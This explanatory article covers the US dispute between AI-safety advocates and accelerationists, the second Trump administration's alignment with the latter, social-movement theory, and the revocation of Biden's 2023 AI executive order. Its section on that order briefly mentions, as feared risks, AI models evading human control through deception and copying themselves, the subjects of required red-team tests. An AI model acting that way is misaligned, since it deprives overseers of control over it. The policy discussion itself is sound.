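# The second Trump administration as a political ally of AI accelerationism

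## The two camps and what each had won by the end of 2024

AI accelerationism is the view that developing artificial intelligence faster, with little regulation, does the most good. Since January 2025 it has had an ally in the US government. Donald Trump's second administration revoked President Joe Biden's main AI order, gave technology investors posts in the White House and tried to stop states from regulating AI. Biden's administration had listened more to people who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, so Trump's election moved federal power from one side of an ongoing dispute to the other.

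The safety camp consists of researchers, advocates, funders and officials who want governments to test, slow or regulate advanced AI because of the catastrophic harm it could do. The accelerationist camp consists of investors, founders, writers and officials, and it formed largely in reaction to the safety camp. Both camps are informal, and some prominent people are hard to place. Elon Musk, for example, signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in training the largest models, and endorsed Trump in July 2024. Many AI ethics researchers and civil rights groups belong to neither camp. They want rules on AI mainly to prevent bias, misinformation and loss of privacy, and they tend to regard talk of extinction as a distraction.

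### What the safety camp believes

Companies train frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, without knowing everything the systems will be able to do. The safety camp fears that such a model could help a malicious user build a biological weapon, or could act against its makers' wishes in ways they cannot stop. It doubts that companies racing one another will hold a product back long enough to check for these dangers. It therefore asks government to require reports and pre-release tests, to hold companies liable for disasters and, in the stronger proposals, to require a licence to train the largest systems.

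In May 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some of the camp's best-known members therefore ran the companies building the technology, which critics emphasized.

Much of the camp's money came from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), a foundation funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to direct charity and that came to see AI as one of the gravest threats to humanity.

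### From effective accelerationism to a lobby

The name "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, is a play on effective altruism. A pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, launched it in May 2022 with a post that drew praise, criticism and puzzlement, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Forbes later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

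That July, beff's *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* gave the reasoning. It starts from the thermodynamic claim that matter tends towards forms that capture more free energy from their surroundings, and it treats life, intelligence and capitalism as successive forms of this kind. It argues that markets adapt well because many people try many different things at once. A regulator, in this account, works from a simplified model of a system too complex to predict, suppresses variety to keep control, and leaves everyone exposed if the people at the top are corrupt. It concludes that the free market should find the uses of a new technology and that accelerationists should help it do so. Verdon also wrote that he had no particular loyalty to biology as the carrier of intelligence.

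The post never explains why people ought to do what the universe favours. A commenter illustrated the problem with a doctor who declines to treat a cancer because a decaying body feeds the ecosystem. The case for markets over regulators does not depend on the physics, though. The safety camp objects to that case because trial and error works only if people survive the errors, and a society that can learn from a failed product may not be able to learn from an engineered pandemic.

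Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, brought the creed to a far larger audience with his 5,200-word "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published on 16 October 2023. He argued that AI will prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics, so anyone who impedes it lets people die, which he called "a form of murder" (404 Media). He also listed "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" among the names of a long campaign against technology. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) called the first argument powerful and the list of enemies a blunder. Delay does have victims, but the argument is decisive only for readers who already think the chance of catastrophe is very small, and the two camps disagree about that chance.

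By the spring of 2024, accelerationism had a lobby in Washington, where IBM and Meta led a loosely coordinated campaign against rules on frontier models. The chipmaker Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, various start-ups and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch joined in. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman who had said he was "freaked out" by advanced AI the year before, was by then unwilling to legislate until someone explained what the threat was.

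It is unclear how much the philosophy mattered to all this. *Trump 2.0 Runs on Tech Accelerationism* (Metcalf, 2025) traces it to the philosopher Nick Land and the blogger Curtis Yarvin, who would have a chief executive rule the country as a monarch, and describes it as a strategy for remaking society without the public's consent. Verdon did credit Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, but he objected to central control, which is very different from wanting a monarch. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* dismisses both effective altruism and e/acc as a thin veneer on the industry's old impulses. That fits the lobby fairly well, since most of its members had commercial reasons to oppose licences that did not depend on e/acc's theory of free energy.

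The industry's leaders also disagreed among themselves. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) coded 14 texts that they published between 2017 and 2025. He found a wide range of views, which became more polarised and, on the whole, more confident in technology after the launch of ChatGPT. The sample is small, and the scores depend on his own coding scheme.

### Access under Biden, and the charge of capture

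The safety camp reached the government mostly by supplying expertise that Washington was short of and philanthropists would pay for. Jason Matheny, for example, was the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely, with $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. He joined Biden's White House in March 2021 and took over the think tank RAND in July 2022. While in government, he recruited Benjamin Buchanan from CSET under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets universities and nonprofits lend staff to federal agencies. Buchanan played a leading role in restricting exports of advanced chips to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

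Congress also had outside help. In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Three senators, two Republicans and a Democrat, were the majority leader's chief lieutenants on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

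RAND came closest to writing policy. In April 2023, Open Philanthropy granted it $5.5 million for research on AI risk. That month, RAND scientist Jeff Alstott circulated a detailed licensing proposal, which he claimed to have shared with about 40 congressional staff of both parties. He asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. Congress passed no licensing law, but at the end of October Biden signed an executive order that, among much else, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. RAND staff had supplied drafts for that part of the order.

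Two days later the British government opened the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm. Vice President Kamala Harris argued in a speech in London that day that harms already under way deserved equal attention. The Biden administration also founded a US AI Safety Institute, which signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on research and testing in August 2024. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that wants far stricter rules on the industry, saw those agreements as a sign that the government had let companies lead their own regulation.

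Accelerationists and their Republican allies took the same facts as evidence that a small network had captured the state. Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, made the fullest case in a letter to Matheny published in September 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He wrote that RAND had helped draft the order, which contained all six recommendations that a RAND official had made in Senate testimony. RAND's president sat on the trust that oversees Anthropic, and RAND's funder also paid for fellows in federal agencies. Cruz thought the result would discourage innovation and "protect powerful and established AI companies". He also charged that "safety" was a pretext for controlling what Americans could say, as he believed the administration had already done on social media.

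Some critics on the left had made the first half of this argument a year earlier. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that only a few companies could cope with a licensing regime, so licences would entrench them.

The people under attack responded to the criticism. Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, said that it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk or direct them to particular offices, and pointed out that other organisations fund congressional fellows too. Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, promised that any returns would go to his philanthropy. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had answered only to Biden and the senior White House staff, and that Trump had used the same hiring law. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, countered that rules aimed at frontier models fall on companies with vast resources and spare everyone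 else. Levine and Raji may both be right, since an exemption for small developers helps a start-up only until it wants to train a frontier model.

The record shows money, access and a shared outlook, but not a donor dictating a rule. Cruz was also wrong to call Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, because the money had gone from Moskovitz and his foundation to OpenAI and Anthropic. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had publicly opposed licensing in June 2023, which is evidence against the idea that the network was taking orders from Anthropic. The secrecy is harder to defend. Besides Alstott's request, there was a 2022 Open Philanthropy document stating that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. The document also welcomed ideological diversity, but neither passage was on Horizon's page about the programme a year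 later.

### Why investors backed Trump

Accelerationists had access to Washington under Biden. When Andreessen published his manifesto, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, was listening to him and had invited him to his next AI forum, according to Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023). Lack of access therefore cannot explain why Andreessen and other leading investors turned to Trump.

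Money partly explains the support for Trump. The encyclopedia article *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* cites a New York Times account in which Biden's proposed minimum income tax on billionaires moved Andreessen towards Trump. When Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz announced their support on their podcast in July 2024, they complained of plans to tax unrealised gains, the administration's hostility to cryptocurrency and its approach to AI. Andreessen later put more weight on AI. In December 2024 he told the journalist Bari Weiss that officials had told him in May that they expected two or three large companies to control AI under close government supervision, and that he had left resolved to endorse Trump. This is his own recollection of private meetings, given after Trump had won. It closely matches the capture complaint, and suggests why a venture capitalist, who invests in companies that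 are not yet large, would take that complaint personally.

Independently of the investors, Trump had already promised at a rally in Iowa in December 2023 to cancel Biden's AI order and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans. The Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the pledge to repeal the order, on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas, and proposed instead AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The passage was a few lines long and did not mention catastrophic risk, testing or the states. Investors and the party's base thus both wanted the repeal, investors for growth and the base for free speech.

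### The veto of SB 1047

The safety camp's worst defeat of 2024 came in Democratic-run California. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and protect whistleblowers. The attorney general could have sued them over disasters such as mass casualties. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August.

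Much of the industry fought the bill. OpenAI wrote to oppose it, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told Congress fifteen months earlier that regulation was essential. Anthropic first asked for changes, then told the governor, in words quoted by the AI Now Institute, that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Eight Democratic members of Congress wrote that they were very concerned about the bill's effect on California's innovation economy, and Nancy Pelosi called it ill-informed. Musk, by then campaigning for Trump, supported it.

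Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models did as much harm, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Supporters could reply that the bill was deliberately narrow, to answer the complaint that safety rules crush small firms. The AI Now Institute, which is critical of the extinction debate, attributes the veto to industry pressure and thinks the fight made it more common to treat regulation and innovation as opposed. Party lines in the dispute were looser than the presidential campaign implied, since prominent Democrats stopped a safety bill that one of Trump's largest backers wanted.

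### Assets in December 2024

The safety camp still had money and people. Open Philanthropy had given RAND another $2.5 million that year, which Matheny put into policy training and research, and the camp's experts worked across the think tanks Congress relies on. The camp had also won a federal testing institute, which had signed two agreements, and the passage of a bill by California's legislature. But it had no federal statute. Two RAND researchers had warned in April that a new president could overturn Biden's order, and had urged Congress to consider something more permanent. Even the outgoing administration had begun to move away from the camp's priorities. In October, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, gave a speech on AI and national security that put American investment and the race with China first.

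The accelerationists' candidate had won the election. Trump had promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and on 5 December he named David Sacks, an investor and podcast host who had raised money for him, as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Republicans were about to control both houses of Congress, and Cruz was about to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. Cruz had recently asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign groups seeking to influence US AI policy had failed to register as foreign agents. The committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) names the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research nonprofit, as his main example. But neither camp had won a federal AI law, and states could still pass their own.

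## What movement theory says a government ally does

For half a century, sociologists have studied how protest movements behave when governments welcome them or shut them out. Much of the evidence comes from American disputes over civil rights, abortion, nuclear weapons and guns, in which movements repeatedly gained and lost allies in office. This research offers some basis for predicting how the accelerationists would behave after gaining such an ally, and how the safety camp would behave after losing one.

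### How a countermovement forms

David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg set out the modern theory of countermovements in *Movements, Countermovements, and the Structure of Political Opportunity* (1996). They defined a countermovement as a network of people and organisations that opposes an existing movement, makes rival claims on the state and competes with that movement for media and public attention. The definition does not require marches, poverty or much unity. In *Environmental Countermovements* (2019), Brulle and Aronczyk apply it to opponents of climate policy, whom they describe as loosely coordinated groups with varied objectives.

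Meyer and Staggenborg named three conditions under which countermovements arise: the original movement shows signs of success, its goals threaten some group's interests, and political allies are available to help the opposition organise. All three held in the American dispute over AI by the spring of 2024. The safety camp had Biden's executive order, licensing threatened anyone who hoped to build or fund a frontier model cheaply, and Trump had promised to cancel the order. The conditions explain the accelerationist lobby better than they explain the philosophy, since Beff Jezos launched effective accelerationism seventeen months before Biden signed the order.

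Mayer Zald and Bert Useem had dealt more directly with the state in *Movement and Countermovement Interaction* (1987). They observed that a movement with visible effects gives its opponents both a reason to organise and an example of how to do it. They also argued that government officials may either referee between two movements or take a side, helping one to organise and obstructing the other. In a Czech review, *Kontrahnutí v perspektivách sociologie sociálních hnutí*, Vidomus (2011) counts their chapter and the 1996 article among the founding texts of the field, but warns that the founders did not all mean the same thing by "countermovement".

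Some researchers find this approach too mechanical because it reduces the countermovement to a reaction against whoever organised first, according to AISLF's *Mouvement/contre-mouvement*, a call for papers from the association of French-speaking sociologists. Roggeband's *Understanding the Dynamics of Opposition to Gender Equality* likewise notes that the concept depends on the order in which movements appear and on whether their claims conflict. The criticism partly applies here. Verdon's account of markets and thermodynamics was a programme of its own, and from January 2025 the safety camp had to react. The term "countermovement" describes where the accelerationists came from, but it is little help in identifying which camp is on the defensive at a given moment.

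### What an ally supplies

Sociologists use "political opportunity" to mean the features of the political setting that make a movement more or less likely to mobilise or win. Lists of these features vary, but Almeida (2019) gives the usual core: access to decision-makers, conflict among elites, shifting political alignments, influential allies and declining repression. An elite ally is a person or body that uses official power on a movement's behalf.

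The civil rights movement offers the best-known example of what such allies can do. According to research reviewed in *Protest and Political Opportunities* (Meyer, 2004), the Supreme Court's ruling against segregated schools mattered partly because it persuaded black Americans that change was possible, and organisers used it to educate and recruit. Presidents Kennedy and Johnson made the cause more respectable by speaking for it, and their administrations made organising safer by protecting civil rights workers. An ally in government can change the rules, lend authority to a movement's claims and make the movement less risky to support. A hostile government can use the same powers against a movement by withdrawing rules, questioning its leaders' motives or making its work riskier.

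Federal help weakened over time. Urban riots strained officials' sympathy for civil rights, and fiscal and political constraints limited what the government would do. The presidents had their own reasons for wanting racial reform, including the votes of black Americans who had moved north, and they weighed it against their other goals.

Some allies belong to the movement. Wayne Santoro and Gail McGuire (1997) used the term "institutional activists" for movement participants who hold government posts and pursue the movement's goals through ordinary official channels. Jasper goes further in *Players and Arenas Formerly Known as the State* and wants researchers to break "the state" down into particular people and the arenas in which they meet. The book he introduces includes a study of leaders of the PRD, a left-wing Mexican party, who held positions in several organisations at once and could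 move resources between them. Such officials bring their contacts, expertise and assumptions into government, where they also answer to a superior who can dismiss them and work with colleagues who have other goals.

By this definition, the safety camp had institutional activists, including Matheny, before its opponents did. But an official counts as a movement's ally, rather than an expert on loan to the government, only if they use their post to advance aims the movement already had.

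### Why people with access rarely protest

Peter Eisinger (1973) introduced the idea of political opportunity to explain why some American cities had riots over race and poverty in the late 1960s and others did not. Riots were most likely in cities whose governments were partly open to citizens and partly closed. Very open cities gave residents official ways to seek redress, and very closed ones suppressed or discouraged dissent before it turned into riots. Charles Tilly (1978) extended the claim to whole countries and to the choice of tactics. On this view, protest becomes more frequent as a closed government begins to open, then less frequent as it opens further.

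In a hypothetical example, tenants in three cities want rent control, and winning it would be worth 100 to them. The burden of attending a council hearing is 5. The burden of demonstrating is 20, or 50 in the closed city, where the police arrest demonstrators. The value of each tactic is its chance of success times 100, minus its burden.

| City | Hearing | Demonstration | Tenants' best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
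| Open | 50% chance, value 45 | 60% chance, value 40 | Attend the hearing |
| Partly open | 5% chance, value 0 | 40% chance, value 20 | Demonstrate |
| Closed | 0% chance, value −5 | 2% chance, value −48 | Stay at home |

Demonstrations are most likely to succeed in an open city, where officials are receptive to a group's demands, but groups there don't hold them because a hearing works nearly as well and takes much less effort. Groups in a closed city don't demonstrate either, because they have little chance of success. The absence of protest therefore doesn't show whether a group is powerful or suppressed, and an observer has to look at what the group obtains by other means.

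Jami and Peoples (2022; abstract in the University of Wisconsin–Madison reading list *Political Opportunities and Contexts*, 2015, later updated by its compiler) found cross-national evidence for the curve in four decades of survey data from more than 90 countries. People in middling democracies were the most likely to sign petitions, join boycotts and attend peaceful protests, while people in the most repressive and the most representative countries were the least likely. Jami and Peoples measured opportunity by how democratic a country was, so their result bears on the general claim much more than on a single movement that gains or loses access within one democracy.

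### Threat, and the side that loses its ally

A movement can also mobilise because it stands to lose something, which sociologists call threat. *Conceptualizing Political Opportunity* (Meyer and Minkoff 2004) discusses research by Meyer showing that anti-nuclear activists in the United States reached their widest audiences when government policy looked most hostile and official routes to influence seemed closed. The activists were also least likely to get the policies they wanted at those times. The pattern is similar for environmentalists and both sides of the abortion dispute.

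Abortion is the longest-running case. Staggenborg, in *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict* (2024), applies the 1996 theory to it and finds that a victory tends to shift momentum to the losing side. After the Supreme Court legalised abortion nationally in *Roe v. Wade* (1973), abortion's opponents sought a constitutional amendment in Congress, failed, and then worked in state legislatures, the courts and outside clinics. When the court overturned *Roe* in *Dobbs* (2022), supporters of abortion rights took up the fight in the states. Voters in Kansas, which usually elects Republicans, rejected an attempt to remove abortion protections from the state constitution. In Ohio, campaigners made more than 700,000 phone calls for a 2023 measure that added such protections to the state constitution.

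Activists on both sides of the abortion debate understood that threat could be useful to them. After a 1992 ruling in which the Supreme Court kept *Roe* but allowed further restrictions, each movement quickly said it had lost.

*Movement-Countermovement Dynamics and Mobilizing the Electorate* (2018) finds the same effect in elections. It examines Senate voting in the 2010 midterms, when the conservative Tea Party movement was holding rallies across the country. Democratic voting increased most in the counties with the most rally activity. The article argues that the rallies showed the Tea Party might win, and that opposing organisations then told voters this would threaten their interests. On this account, the threat would have had little effect if those organisations had not publicised it.

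In the 1996 article, Meyer and Staggenborg also proposed that conflicts between opposing movements are most likely to arise and persist where authority is divided, as it is in the United States among the branches of the federal government and between Washington and the states. A movement that loses in one arena can try another, and its opponents can seldom risk leaving it unopposed there. *Opposing movement strategies in U.S. abortion politics* (Meyer and Staggenborg, 2008) analysed events that the New York Times reported between 1959 and 1996 and found that both movements shaped their strategies in response to political opportunities and to each other. A movement with an ally at the top of the federal government therefore has a strong interest in closing the other arenas, where its opponents can continue the conflict.

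Winning can divide a movement. *Roe* had given abortion's opponents a common target for nearly fifty years, and once it was overturned they disagreed about whether to pursue state bans, restrictions on travel and abortion pills, or a more generous welfare state. Threat can mobilise the losing side, but not indefinitely. Staggenborg points out that movements need victories to keep going, and she doubts that supporters of abortion rights can stay mobilised for as long as their opponents did.

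### What the tests found

Tests of political opportunity against other explanations have had mixed results. Few had been done by 2004, and Meyer blames much of the inconsistency on how scholars framed the theory and chose their variables. Studies that followed a single movement over time, such as civil rights or the women's movement, tended to find that protest grew as government opened up. Those movements had started near the closed end of Tilly's curve, where he would expect this. Comparisons between cities or countries were more likely to show the whole curve.

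Meyer and Minkoff ran statistical models of the American civil rights movement and got different results depending on how broadly they defined opportunity and whether they were explaining protest, the founding of organisations or changes in policy. The results also depended on whether they assumed that activists respond to formal changes in the system or to signals that a cause has become more welcome. A finding that "opportunity" promotes "mobilisation" is thus hard to apply to another case unless both words mean the same thing there.

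Earlier theory assumed a rough symmetry between opposing movements and neglected how differences in funding affect their growth. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements* (2021) follows 26 gun control and 29 gun rights groups from 1945 to 2015. Consistent with that symmetry, both sides grew during policy fights and after events that drew attention to guns, but the side with more stable revenue sustained its growth for longer. Gun rights groups had the financial advantage and depended far less on dramatic events. For the AI dispute, this suggests that the safety camp's growth after losing its ally should depend a good deal on whether its donors keep giving, and that outrage can't easily make up for a lack of steady funding.

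### The charge that the concept explains everything

Jeff Goodwin and James Jasper made the most damaging criticism. They argued, in Meyer's summary, that the concept of political opportunity promises to explain too much, because it leaves little room for activists' own choices. They also thought it explains too little, because its mechanical account does not apply to many movements. William Gamson and Meyer, who were sympathetic to the concept, had warned in 1996 that it was in danger of becoming "a sponge" that absorbs every aspect of a movement's surroundings.

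If opportunity and threat can both encourage a movement, with a friendly government raising its hopes and a hostile one raising its fears, then any growth will confirm the theory. A researcher who already knows that a movement grew can always find something in the political setting to explain it.

Defenders of the theory reply that it becomes testable once scholars say which outcome they are explaining and for whom. Meyer and Minkoff separate the opportunity to win policy from the opportunity to mobilise, because hostile policy may reduce the first while increasing the second. They also separate changes that affect everybody from those that matter to a single constituency. For example, the decline in lynching gave black Americans space to organise but probably did nothing for anyone else. Meyer adds that a movement is a coalition whose members may react differently to the same event. These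 distinctions answer the charge that the theory is empty, but they make it less general. They do less to answer the complaint about choice, because a list of opportunities does not explain why one organisation hires lobbyists while another hires organisers.

Other scholars would replace the framework, as Jasper does with players and arenas. Goldstone (2004) proposes a single field in which officials, allied groups, countermovements and the public all act on one another, and a movement's prospects depend on all of these relationships. His version suits the AI dispute, where the same person might be an investor, a donor and a government adviser within a year, but it is harder to test because a field that includes everybody rules out few outcomes.

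### Does the theory fit a camp of investors?

Most of movement theory's classic subjects were people excluded from ordinary politics, but accelerationism's best-known advocates were rich and had access to government under both Biden and Trump. One would not expect them to march under either president, so the lack of accelerationist marches is very weak evidence for anything.

Movement scholarship also covers groups with economic interests and privileged access to government. Economic interests have always been common in countermovements. Brulle and Aronczyk quote Gale's 1986 observation that countermovements typically represent the interests that an emerging movement challenges. Goldstone argues that excluded outsiders are not typical of movements, and that movements and protest are more often part of a portfolio of methods that politically active leaders and groups use to influence politics.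 A manifesto, a podcast, a campaign donation and a White House post fit easily into such a portfolio. Useem and Zald's *From Pressure Group to Social Movement* (1982) describes a close precedent, in which supporters of nuclear power, who had long had privileged access in Washington, adopted the methods of a movement after their opponents gained ground.

A sceptic could call the accelerationist camp an industry lobby with a philosophy attached, and explain its success by money and access without movement theory. Both accounts predict that investors will win from inside the government, so such victories cannot decide between them. But if the camp is only a lobby, its members' positions should closely follow their commercial interests, and its ideas should matter little to people with nothing to gain financially. Movement theory is much more useful than a theory of lobbying for predicting how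 the safety camp will respond. It applies to the accelerationists only with reservations, but it fits the relationship between the two camps better.

### Four expectations

The research supports four expectations about the period after January 2025, though not equally well. Each could turn out to be wrong.

A camp with allies in government should win from inside it, with little protest. This follows from the curve and from the work on institutional activists. Investors seldom march anyway, so the evidence has to come from whether officials with ties to the camp proposed and drafted the policies, and whether those policies matched what the camp had already asked for. It would count against the expectation if the main gains came only after a large public campaign, or if the camp's people held office while others made the decisions for unrelated reasons. For example, national security officials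 might want fast AI development because of China, regardless of e/acc.

The theory predicts that the safety camp will grow and take its case to other arenas. Hostile policy tends to increase mobilisation, and the division of authority in the United States leaves courts, Congress, state capitals and elections open to the losers. Growth would show up in budgets, staff, membership and new organisations, and a change of arena would show up in more activity outside the federal executive. California's fight over SB 1047 took place in 2024, before the administration took office, so state activity counts as evidence only if it has increased since then. If the camp shrank, or simply waited in Washington for a friendlier president, that would contradict the theory. Growth alone would not confirm it, because people may join out of alarm at a new AI system or an accident rather than at the loss of an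 ally. The timing of the growth and the reasons donors and recruits give would help to separate these causes.

If movement theory is right, the administration will support the accelerationists only as long as doing so suits its own coalition. Allies in office have their own voters and aims, as the presidents of the civil rights era did. Before the election, investors and the Republican base wanted Biden's executive order on AI repealed for different reasons. The prediction would be wrong if the administration kept to the accelerationists' programme after an important part of its coalition turned against the programme, or after events made it politically damaging to defend. It can therefore be tested only at times when supporting the accelerationists hurt the administration politically.

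Gains that the ally makes by executive action should be easy to undo. This expectation comes more from American law than from sociology, since a president can revoke a predecessor's executive order alone, while repealing a statute takes both houses of Congress and usually the president's signature. In movement research, Meyer and Minkoff distinguish a policy's adoption from its funding, its implementation and its effect on practice, which do not always change together. A new president could restore a testing requirement in a day, but could not as quickly rehire the people who knew how to run the tests or recall a model that companies had released in the meantime. The expectation would be wrong if executive changes lasted, whether because Congress wrote them into law, later officials chose to keep them or their practical effects survived the repeal. Until a president with different views takes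 office, the only complete test is what happened to the gains that the safety camp had made by executive action.

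## Revoking the 2023 executive order on AI

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, was the safety camp's main federal achievement. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Agencies had spent more than fourteen months carrying it out, and some of the surveys, guidance and offices they had produced remained after the revocation. The administration did not decide the future of the most important of these until June.

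### What the order asked of AI companies

The 36-page order mostly gave instructions to federal agencies, on subjects ranging from housing discrimination to job training. The safety camp cared most about a short section on "dual-use foundation models". The Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Its three examples are helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception, which was the safety camp's most disputed fear.

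The order told the Commerce Department to make companies developing such models report three things to the government:

- their training plans, and how they protected the training process from attackers;
- who held the finished model's parameters, and how they guarded them against theft;
- the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards, was to prepare guidance for the tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities or a model's ability to copy itself. The reporting section did not let the government block a model's release, so it fell well short of the licensing that some in the camp wanted.

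Nobody can measure a model's dangers before it exists, so the order used computing power as a stand-in. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners also had to report computing clusters that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the 10^26 threshold in about twelve days, though real training runs are much less efficient. Newsom argued against SB 1047 that size is a poor guide to danger. The same objection applies to the order, and the lower biological threshold addresses it only in part.

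The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from companies to judge whether American industry can support the national defence. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs such surveys, therefore had to justify a safety measure in terms of defence supply. In the Federal Register (2024) it argued that makers of aircraft, surveillance equipment and security software would need these models, so the government had to know who was building them, how reliable they were and whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them. The bureau also wanted to prepare for adversaries who might use the models to develop weapons. Inside Government Contracts (2024), written by government-contracts lawyers, interpreted this as government interest in buying AI and advised contractors that the survey might show officials which models were secure enough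 to use in defence.

Critics thought President Biden was stretching his powers. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the White House "should not have tried to make AI laws by executive decree" (R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*). The Defense Production Act does explicitly allow the government to collect information for studies of industry, and the order's reporting section asked for little else. But as Thierer's complaint suggests, the order's great weakness was that Congress had never voted for it.

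### How much of it bound anyone

The bureau implemented the reporting duty through a single survey. On 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline, it sent a mandatory questionnaire to the companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop these models. The answers were confidential, so outsiders could not check whether the survey had revealed a danger or delayed a product.

In September 2024 the bureau proposed to make reporting permanent. Every quarter, companies above the threshold would notify it of what they had done and what they planned for the next six months, then answer any questions from the bureau within 30 days. A company that stopped such work would have to keep confirming this for seven quarters. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training, welcomed the proposal as "a promising first step". The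 proposal had not been finalised when Biden left office.

The bureau expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies, all of them rich, and to take new respondents about 5,000 hours of work a year in total. With 15 companies, that would be about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. The bureau noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks how companies train their models, estimates that Grok 3, which Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, used several times the threshold amount. The government therefore gave up its right to reports just as released models were beginning to exceed the threshold.

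A second proposal would have made American cloud companies report foreign customers who used their servers to train large models. The Commerce Department published it in January 2024 but did not finalize it under Biden. It built on an order about malicious cyber activity that Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. The 2025 revocations did not affect that order.

### Two orders in four days

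Trump's first step was to revoke the AI order through Executive Order 14148, which by the White House's later count rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. The Federal Register (2025) lists the AI order between one that ended Covid-19 vaccination requirements for federal workers and one that imposed sanctions over violence in the West Bank. The new order's opening statement of purpose attacks diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism" and does not mention AI. A later section told two of Trump's domestic advisers to review everything agencies had done under the listed orders.

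Trump targeted the AI order specifically, even though he revoked it in a general purge of Biden's policies. He had promised for more than a year to repeal this order, and he kept Biden's other recent AI order, which sought to speed up the building of data centres, until 23 July 2025, according to the legal database Counsel Stack. Accelerationists saw the repeal as a defeat for their opponents. Bob Gourley, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, wrote that "AI doomers & decels" had worked hard for the order and that scrapping it was a great move (The Washington Times (2025)). "Decel" is the movement's slang for a person who wants to slow technology down.

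The second step, on 23 January, dealt with AI alone. Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It required the president's science adviser, his national security adviser and David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, to review every action that agencies had taken under Biden's order. If they found that an action was an obstacle to dominance, the agency responsible had to suspend, revise or rescind it, or propose doing so. The same officials had 180 days to produce a new plan, which became the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

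The law limited how quickly agencies could act on the review. An agency can withdraw guidance at once, but before repealing a final regulation, it usually has to propose the repeal and take public comments. The order therefore told agencies to grant every exemption the law allowed while they worked on formal changes, which let officials weaken a rule before they could lawfully repeal it.

### The administration's reasons

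The White House claimed that Biden's order imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control" and would stifle private innovation (White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025)). By December 2025 Trump was describing it as an "attempt to paralyze this industry" (White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). That description is hard to accept for the order's reporting section, because Commerce's own estimates put the paperwork at a few hundred hours, which would not paralyse a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

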